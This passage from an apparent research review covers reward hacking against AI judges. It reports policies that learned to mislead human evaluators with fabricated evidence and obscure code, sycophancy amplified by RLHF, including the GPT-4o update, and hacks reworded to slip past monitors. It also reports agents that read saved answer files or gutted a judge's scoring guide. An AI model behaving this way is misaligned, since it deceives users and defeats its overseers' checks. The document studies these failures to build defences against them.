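The judge's quality matters. Policies hacked the DeepMind judge faster after the team weakened it, and within each of Wang's three families, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. Hacking was also faster when Brown-Cohen and Kenton cut the number of training problems to a fifth. The policy's accuracy matters too, because a less accurate policy gives training more wrong answers to reinforce.

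Results also vary by chance from run to run. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no gain in accuracy. In the other two, it did not rise. A single run without such a rise is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe, even for the same policy and kind of problem.

It is less clear whether the judge's ability matters in itself or only in comparison with the policy's. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening a judge lowers both its own ability and its ability relative to the policy's, so their experiment cannot separate the two.

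Wang tried to separate them. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy. If the lead determined the speed, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, $h$ reached one half after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge. Both this comparison and a second one were planned in advance, and the second also suggested that the lead did not determine the speed. Across all 12 pairs, though, neither the judge's initial discrimination nor its lead over the policy clearly predicted the speed.

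All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policies they trained. The exception, a 0.6B judge used with the 1.5B policy, solved about as many problems as the policy, and there was no sign in that run that the lead mattered. The study therefore does not settle whether the lead matters when the judge is clearly weaker than the policy, as it would be if a developer used today's model to train its successor.

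## When the human raters are misled

In the failures described so far, the judge differed somewhere from the standard it was meant to match, whether human preference, a stronger model or an answer key. Suppose instead that a judge agrees with its human raters on every response, including those that training has yet to produce. The policy can still learn to exploit any mistake the raters make consistently, because the judge makes it too.

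### Errors that count as matches

If the human raters in the worked example were misled by the 1% of responses that are exploits, as the judge is, their agreement with the judge would rise from 98% to 100%. Best-of-256 would still return an exploit 92% of the time, but the raters would approve of it.

For verdicts of right or wrong, simple arithmetic shows what an agreement rate leaves open. Let $h$ be the raters' accuracy, $A$ the agreement rate, and $x$ the share of all cases in which the judge disagrees with the raters and is right. The judge's accuracy is then

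$$a = h - (1-A) + 2x.$$

At 100% agreement, $x$ is zero and the judge is exactly as accurate as the raters. Below that, the judge's accuracy also depends on $x$, which an agreement study does not measure. If raters are right 80% of the time and a judge agrees with them 85% of the time, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. A judge that was always right would agree with these raters only 80% of the time, so a developer choosing by agreement rate would reject it in favor of one that repeated some of the raters' mistakes.

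### Quick choices, informed choices and correct answers

"What people prefer" can mean what raters choose in the few minutes they have, or what they would choose with enough time and information to check. Either can differ from what is correct or good for the user. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may prefer a reassuring answer at first and a cautious one after looking up the interaction, but which answer is correct depends on the medicines. Even informed people can prefer an answer that is wrong or does them no good, because experts can share a false belief and people can knowingly enjoy flattery.

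An agreement study measures how often an AI judge matches the study's labels, which usually record the raters' quick choices. The labels record informed choices only if the raters had the time, knowledge and materials to check the responses. They record which response is correct only if they come from something like an answer key.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far quick choices can drift from correct answers during training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

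### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

The first task was to answer questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from three to five people who read without a time limit, so the answer key is itself an informed human judgment used as a proxy for the truth. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

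For question answering, the team trained policies with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

The team then hired 35 people to evaluate the answers and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They did not know which policy had produced a response, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Each comparison used 250 questions.

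| Task and reward | Human approval | Correctness | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | Little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | Little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

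The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training. In all three settings, the human evaluators thought the policy had improved when it had not. With the task-specific reward model, a judge that copied them perfectly would have kept 100% agreement while its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

The programming reward also shows that a worse judge can agree more with human evaluators. The reward, based on two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The full set of tests, which served as the answer key, had a correlation of only 0.49.

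Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the policy's training, and carelessness does not explain this. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. On the reading questions, the policy invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more convincing. One wrong answer cited made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing.

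When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the reward for question answering did not depend on how well the policy explained its answers. Someone relying on quick ratings could therefore have preferred the policies that had not improved.

Reading a few examples might not expose this problem, because the developer can be misled too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on this one.

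### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran one of the question-answering experiments and objected to its design. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this extract did not contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a policy can learn to give convincing answers much more easily than correct ones.

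With these limits in place, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, the policy did little better than chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

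The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design. People with limited time cannot check a long passage either, and the judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text. The team also noted that common training software truncates inputs, and that nothing in the prompts or rewards explicitly encouraged deception. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier research had other help in checking arguments, and that the 2024 paper never mentions the truncation. (An appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them.)

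The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading policies, at least on the reading task. The human measurements still show that people can approve more of a policy's errors after training even though the policy has not improved. The rerun also covered only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the policy saw the full problem in about two-thirds of cases and the reward came from running the code. But the programming training also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training.

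Rewarding persuasion directly can produce similar behavior. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model rewarded only for the outcome of its persuasion found shortcuts that were effective but misaligned. Training could also make it worse at recognizing fabricated claims. Neither telling the model which strategies were acceptable nor first training it on good examples reliably prevented the problem.

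### How a slight leaning becomes a habit

Training can amplify even small mistakes by raters. One example is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

Suppose raters choose the response that agrees with the user 55% of the time, other things being equal, and a reward model learns this preference exactly. With the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used, agreement adds $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ to the reward. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by $e^{0.20/0.1} \approx 7.4$. If half of the base policy's responses agreed with the user, 88% would agree after training, or 98% with $\beta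 = 0.05$.

The reward model in this example predicts its raters without error. The raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, and optimization trains the policy to agree nearly every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how such a preference in the data tilts the reward and then changes the policy's behavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model involved feedback from users. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and four days later it started to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

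OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29. It gave a more detailed account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

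Several reward signals were involved, so this was not a test of a single validated AI judge. The accounts do not give the signals' weights or any agreement rates, and they do not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift.

The checks before release also missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals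 from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a less favorable account of the warnings. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. Users in the A/B tests had returned to it more often, and management gave priority to that measure. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, the user metrics did not reflect the doubts of people who had examined the model closely.

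The A/B tests were a weak check on the thumbs ratings because both recorded users' immediate reactions. If users like flattery, it raises the reward and also improves the results of the test meant to catch a bad reward. A longer A/B test might not have helped unless it measured something other than whether users liked the model.

OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let some users try updates early. It also committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

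According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in the reward when training its next major model. On a fixed set of test messages, the average score fell from 0.145 with GPT-4o to 0.052 with GPT-5's standard version. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The live results are more reassuring because the messages were not chosen in advance. But the card does not explain how OpenAI validated the score, or whether the same scoring method produced the live figures. If it did, the live figures could leave out any flattery that the score does not detect.

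### Would better-informed raters solve the problem?

A natural reply is that these cases are a reason to use better raters. Raters with more time, information and expertise should choose correctly more often, and a judge that agrees with them should be a safer reward.

On the reading task, people with three minutes gave the wrong verdict more than 40% of the time even before training, judged against the verdicts of people with no time limit. Some of that difference comes from pooling several readers' answers and from counting "unsure" as disagreement with the policy, but more time probably helped too. Results also improved greatly in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, which gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Because both gained access at once, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from giving the passage to the reward model.

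Expertise may also help. OpenAI reports in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Responses that fell short of the desired behavior became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI did not run the same process with ordinary raters, so this is only indirect evidence for using experts. Raters can also get help from a model that looks for mistakes, as the critic did for the AI judge in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiments.

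How far the gap would narrow is unknown. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill or time limits, and their student programmers were fooled even though they could run the code. Better labels also do not necessarily make the judge better informed. If experts label responses after consulting a document that the judge cannot read, the judge can match their labels only by relying on cues that correlate with correct answers, and a policy can learn to imitate those cues.

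Informed raters also make agreement rates easier to interpret, because a disagreement can be the rater's mistake instead of the judge's. To measure factual errors in GPT-5's answers, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access, which agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the checkers had. In the formula above, the grader is more accurate than the checkers if $x$ exceeds 12.5%, meaning it is right in more than half of the disagreements. OpenAI did not publish that share, and estimating it requires someone to examine the disagreements.

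## Checking a judge while the policy changes

An offline test cannot cover responses that the policy has not yet learned to write. The most direct remedy is to pause training at intervals, have people label the current policy's responses, and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts.

### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a judge agreed with people on 80% of pairs before training, and the developer wants to know whether agreement has since fallen to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labeled pairs at each of the two checkpoints is roughly

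$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.16 + 0.21}{0.01} \approx 290,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agreement rates. At five minutes a pair, 290 pairs take about 24 hours of rating. A fall to 60% would need only about 80 pairs per checkpoint, while a fall to 75% would need about 1,090.

A developer who compares ten later checkpoints with the first, testing each at the 5% level, has up to a 40% chance of a false alarm even if the judge's accuracy hasn't changed. Keeping that chance at 5% across all ten comparisons takes more pairs, about 490 per checkpoint.

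Agreement can also fall because the responses have become harder to tell apart, as in the summarization experiment of Stiennon and colleagues, so a second person should label each pair to show whether agreement between people has fallen too. The developer needs up to about 540 pairs per checkpoint to test whether the judge's agreement has fallen by ten points more than agreement between people, because the test requires estimating both changes.

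Reviewers should also compare the policy's responses with the base policy's responses to the same prompts, to catch faults that all the policy's responses share. With about 195 comparisons, they have an 80% chance of telling a 60% win rate from an even split. This test would have quickly exposed the policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment that learned to refuse ordinary requests. Reviewers need enough time and information to check the responses, or the policy may mislead them as well.

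### Looking where the judge scores highest

A random sample shows how the judge handles typical responses, but training favors the responses that the judge scores highest. In the worked example, 1% of responses were exploits, and the judge ranked them above everything else. A random sample of 300 would contain about three exploits. If the developer had the judge score 6,000 responses and gave reviewers the top 300, about 60 would be exploits. The extra scoring takes computer time, but reviewers still read only 300 responses.

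The top 300 are deliberately unrepresentative, so the developer also needs a sample from the rest. If reviewers find a fault in a share $f_{\text{top}}$ of the top 5% and $f_{\text{rest}}$ of the others, the overall fault rate is about $0.05 f_{\text{top}} + 0.95 f_{\text{rest}}$.

Some prompts get high scores whatever the response, so it is better to pick the highest-scoring responses to each prompt than the highest scores overall. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit by Landesberg of best-of-4 selection on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Much of the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels came from differences between prompts, so the correlation greatly overstated how well the judge chose among responses to the same prompt.

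Late in training, almost every response may score close to the maximum, as happened in Liu and colleagues' runs. Reviewers could then concentrate on responses that have become much more likely than they were under the base policy, because the theoretical bounds allow the most harm there.

A well-designed audit can still miss rare, severe failures if it reports only an agreement rate. Suppose dangerous medical advice rises from one response in 1,000 to one in 100, and the judge gets every comparison involving it wrong. Agreement falls by less than two percentage points, far too little for an audit of 290 pairs to detect. Even if a random sample of 300 responses contains no dangerous advice, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Developers therefore need to count severe failures separately and search for them with prompts likely to provoke them.

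### Retraining on fresh labels

Fresh labels can also improve the reward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences on the latest policy's responses, training a reward model on them, and optimizing a policy against that model. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labelers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models being tested had 70 million or 160 million.

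Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive at that distance when each round restarted from the original supervised policy. A small amount of overoptimization remained under every design. Within every round, the reward model's scores diverged again from the gold evaluator's as the policy moved far from its starting point.

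Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results. Later reward models therefore had more data, so this result does not show that fresh labels are better than old ones. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. They had the same amount of data in both rounds, so part of the improvement probably came from labeling responses closer to those that training produces.

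The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the supervised policy in each round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. A developer who discovers reward hacking should therefore return to an earlier checkpoint, because training the current policy on a better reward may not repair it.

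These experiments used small models and a simulated labeler, which doesn't get tired as human raters do. Meta's repeated retraining of its role-playing chatbots on fresh user data is a larger example, but it had no comparison run without the fresh data.

A developer whose judge is a general-purpose language model may be able to change only its instructions, which can be much less effective. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tried to make a judge of code quality match reference scores for 54 software directories. Four successive revisions of the instructions, including stricter definitions and extra verification steps, never raised exact agreement above the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This was a gain of only five directories in a single run, and a model had supplied the reference scores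 for 39 of the 54.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

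$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(x,y)\big].$$

A larger reward model supplied the preferences, and in some runs the team made a quarter of the labels wrong. When best-of-N chose from as many as 12,500 responses, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalizing their disagreement eliminated overoptimization. Averaging their scores did not when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

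*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. For each task and model size, the team trained 25 reward models by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each five times. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy offline. The largest ones for summarization averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet reward models with different pretraining disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time.

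Ensembles of reward models picked better summaries than a single reward model did, especially when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-N selection, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when the choice came from an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% when it came from an ensemble whose members did not.

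But no ensemble could correct an error that all its members made. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half were. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members disagree usefully on responses similar to their training data but make the same errors on responses far from it.

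*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the same limit formally. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on an ensemble of $n$ models falls short of the best achievable true reward by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the models share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the policy that is best under the biased reward.

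Afrin and Shihab measure how much independent information a panel provides. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Their panels of four were worth about 1.5. In this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

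They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as human labels or an answer key.

Using a panel of judges helped only modestly in practice. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems and used up to five judges to select one. On average, the full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Selecting by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer on 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer available. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. Afrin and Shihab also derived a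 formal limit on how much harm selection could do, but with only 80 pairs of answers it ruled nothing out, and a useful limit would need about 100,000.

Training can still exploit a panel of AI judges, as Zhou found with a strict ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average verdict of four models from different developers as the reward, and one of the four was also the policy being trained. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy on grade-school math improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

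### Detecting gaming during training

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper signs that a policy has begun to exploit its judge. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, test whether a high score depends on a response's presentation or its content. They make several versions of the response with a different format, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs, and several others with different content in the same format. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average drops in the judge's score, the test statistic is essentially

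$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}}},$$

and a value above 0.6 counts as a warning. One heavily formatted but repetitive response scored 8.2 out of 10 with the judge and 5.1 with people. Its format drop was 0.31 and its content drop was −0.12, meaning that changing the content raised the score, so $G$ is about 1.6. A clear summary that scored about 8 with both had drops of 0.08 and 0.15, which give 0.35.

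The full detector also tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and checks whether answers improve while the reasoning behind them gets worse. Akter and colleagues tested it on four tasks with two sizes of Llama 3 policy, two training methods and two judges. When GPT-4 judged summaries, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The detector raised a warning a median of three checkpoints before people began to prefer the alternative to the policy's responses.

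Across 1,200 cases labeled by people, about 17% of which involved gaming, the detector had a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%. At those rates, 1,000 responses would include 171 that game the judge. The detector would catch 129 of them, miss 42 and wrongly flag 51 others.

The format test alone found only 11% to 18% of cases in which the policy invented facts, agreed with the user regardless of the truth or fabricated citations, because changing the layout of a false claim does not make it less convincing. Correlation tracking caught 67% to 71% of these cases, but it needs up-to-date human ratings. The protocol requires only 100 labeled samples during calibration and makes later audits optional. Reliably detecting a fall in correlation from 0.84 to 0.69, about the size that triggered the warning for GPT-4, takes roughly 115 labeled responses at each checkpoint.

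The warning time may also be shorter in practice, because the protocol sets aside the first five checkpoints for calibration, but the warnings in the summarization runs came at checkpoints 3 and 4.

When the detector fired, the team penalized suspicious formatting, varied the judge or filtered the training data. These changes raised the policy's win rate with people from 52.1% to 60.4%. But once a detector affects the reward, the policy can learn to evade it. Deliberate attempts at evasion lowered the detector's precision to 65.9%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares tracking individual features to whack-a-mole. It adds that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone without moving far in KL divergence, so a KL limit may not reveal the change either.

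### Comparing checkpoints with outside judges

Another approach is to compare responses to the same prompts across checkpoints. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) trained policies about the size of GPT-2 against a reward model and had two outside AI judges rate their responses from 1 to 10. It classified a change as reward hacking if the reward rose while the main judge's rating fell, and as collapse if both fell. In one example, the policy's answer about tax software changed from a sensible one to one recommending the invented products "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose, while one judge's rating fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4.

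In the most aggressive training, with no KL penalty, 37 of 256 changes (14.5%) counted as reward hacking. In three of the 12 settings, reward hacking was visible in the results for individual prompts but not in the averages for each checkpoint. A developer should therefore keep results for each prompt.

But many of these changes may be noise. In the aggressive runs, the reward and the judge's rating both rose 26 times and both fell 27 times. The reward rose while the rating fell 37 times, which were the cases counted as hacking, and the reward fell while the rating rose 30 times. Random changes would produce all four combinations about equally often, and these counts are consistent with that. Each judge rated each response only once, so a small fluctuation could change the classification. Repeated ratings of unchanged responses would show how many apparent cases of hacking arise by chance.

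Abahana also trained a model to predict hacking from measurements taken before each change. It ranked a future case of hacking above another change 82% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it caught 79% of cases, but only one alarm in six was correct. The same prompts could appear in both the training and test data, so the model may do worse on new prompts. Its predictions might help people choose which responses to read first, but they cannot establish that a policy is safe, because the study used only 64 prompts and no human ratings. Outside judges can also share the training judge's errors, as when one policy deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

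### Fixed rules beside a judge

Some failures can be detected without judging quality. Wahi ran systems in which one language model repeatedly edited another's instructions to improve its score on legal and software tasks. In an early prototype, an edit replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced output that the program could not read, so the program gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings were, so the system accepted the broken instructions as an improvement.

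The later system checked every edit against fixed rules before a language model reviewed it. It limited the number of changes, searched for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirmed that the output format still worked. The model could not overrule a rejection by these rules. After an approved edit, the system reran the tests and undid the edit if the pass rate fell.

In about 50 rounds of editing across ten test suites, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six involved edits that made results worse even though the reviewing model had approved them, and one of those cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the placeholder incident, although a person discovered that one.

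Another useful check is a test case that no honest analysis could pass. One suite of 47 contract cases included one by accident, and some models still scored 100% because they had found saved copies of the expected answers. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Wahi also keeps some cases hidden from the models that propose edits and reveals only the overall pass rate on them. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones, which suggests the improvement was not just memorization. Most hidden sets had only four to eight cases, too few to detect much other than a complete failure.

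Fixed rules catch only what their designers anticipated. One edit added phrases that a judge rewarded to every explanation, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% with no improvement in finding defects. On tasks with free-form answers, the final pass rate also depends on an AI judge, so repeating the tests can repeat the judge's error. The work used a single family of models and changed prompts instead of weights. Reinforcement learning generates far more responses and could find loopholes that 50 rounds of editing did not.

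### What a cheap offline test can decide

Offline agreement is quick to measure and can be better than nothing for a developer with a small budget. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that monitors with higher validation accuracy led to less reward hacking. But realistic monitors performed worse than the results for idealized monitors would suggest. When an AI judge monitored training on coding tasks, the policies changed how they presented their hacks. 29% of the hacks had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs.

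An offline test is good for discarding poor judges, as the results with RewardBench 2 and Wang's judges showed. It is also a reasonable basis for light selection, such as choosing the best of 4 or 16 responses from an unchanged policy. The developer can check the selection directly by asking people to compare about 195 selected responses with random ones.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that offline agreement is a poor basis for choosing between two strong judges built in different ways. Offline agreement also does not justify weakening a KL penalty or extending a training run that seems to be going well. A small sample can mislead even on ordinary responses. Wahi tuned a judge until it matched 80% of the reference scores on 15 software directories, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39.

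Long training against a judge also needs fresh human labels. Before the run, the developer should decide when to collect them and what result would stop training, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. A KL limit or a pessimistic selection rule can reduce the damage between rounds of labeling, but neither measures whether people still prefer the policy's responses.

Fresh labels are hardest to get for long tasks, where checking one response could take an expert days. The developer can shorten the task, check parts of it with a program, or have a critic help the reviewers, as in debate training. If reviewers still cannot tell good work from bad, collecting more of their labels will not make the judge a safe reward.
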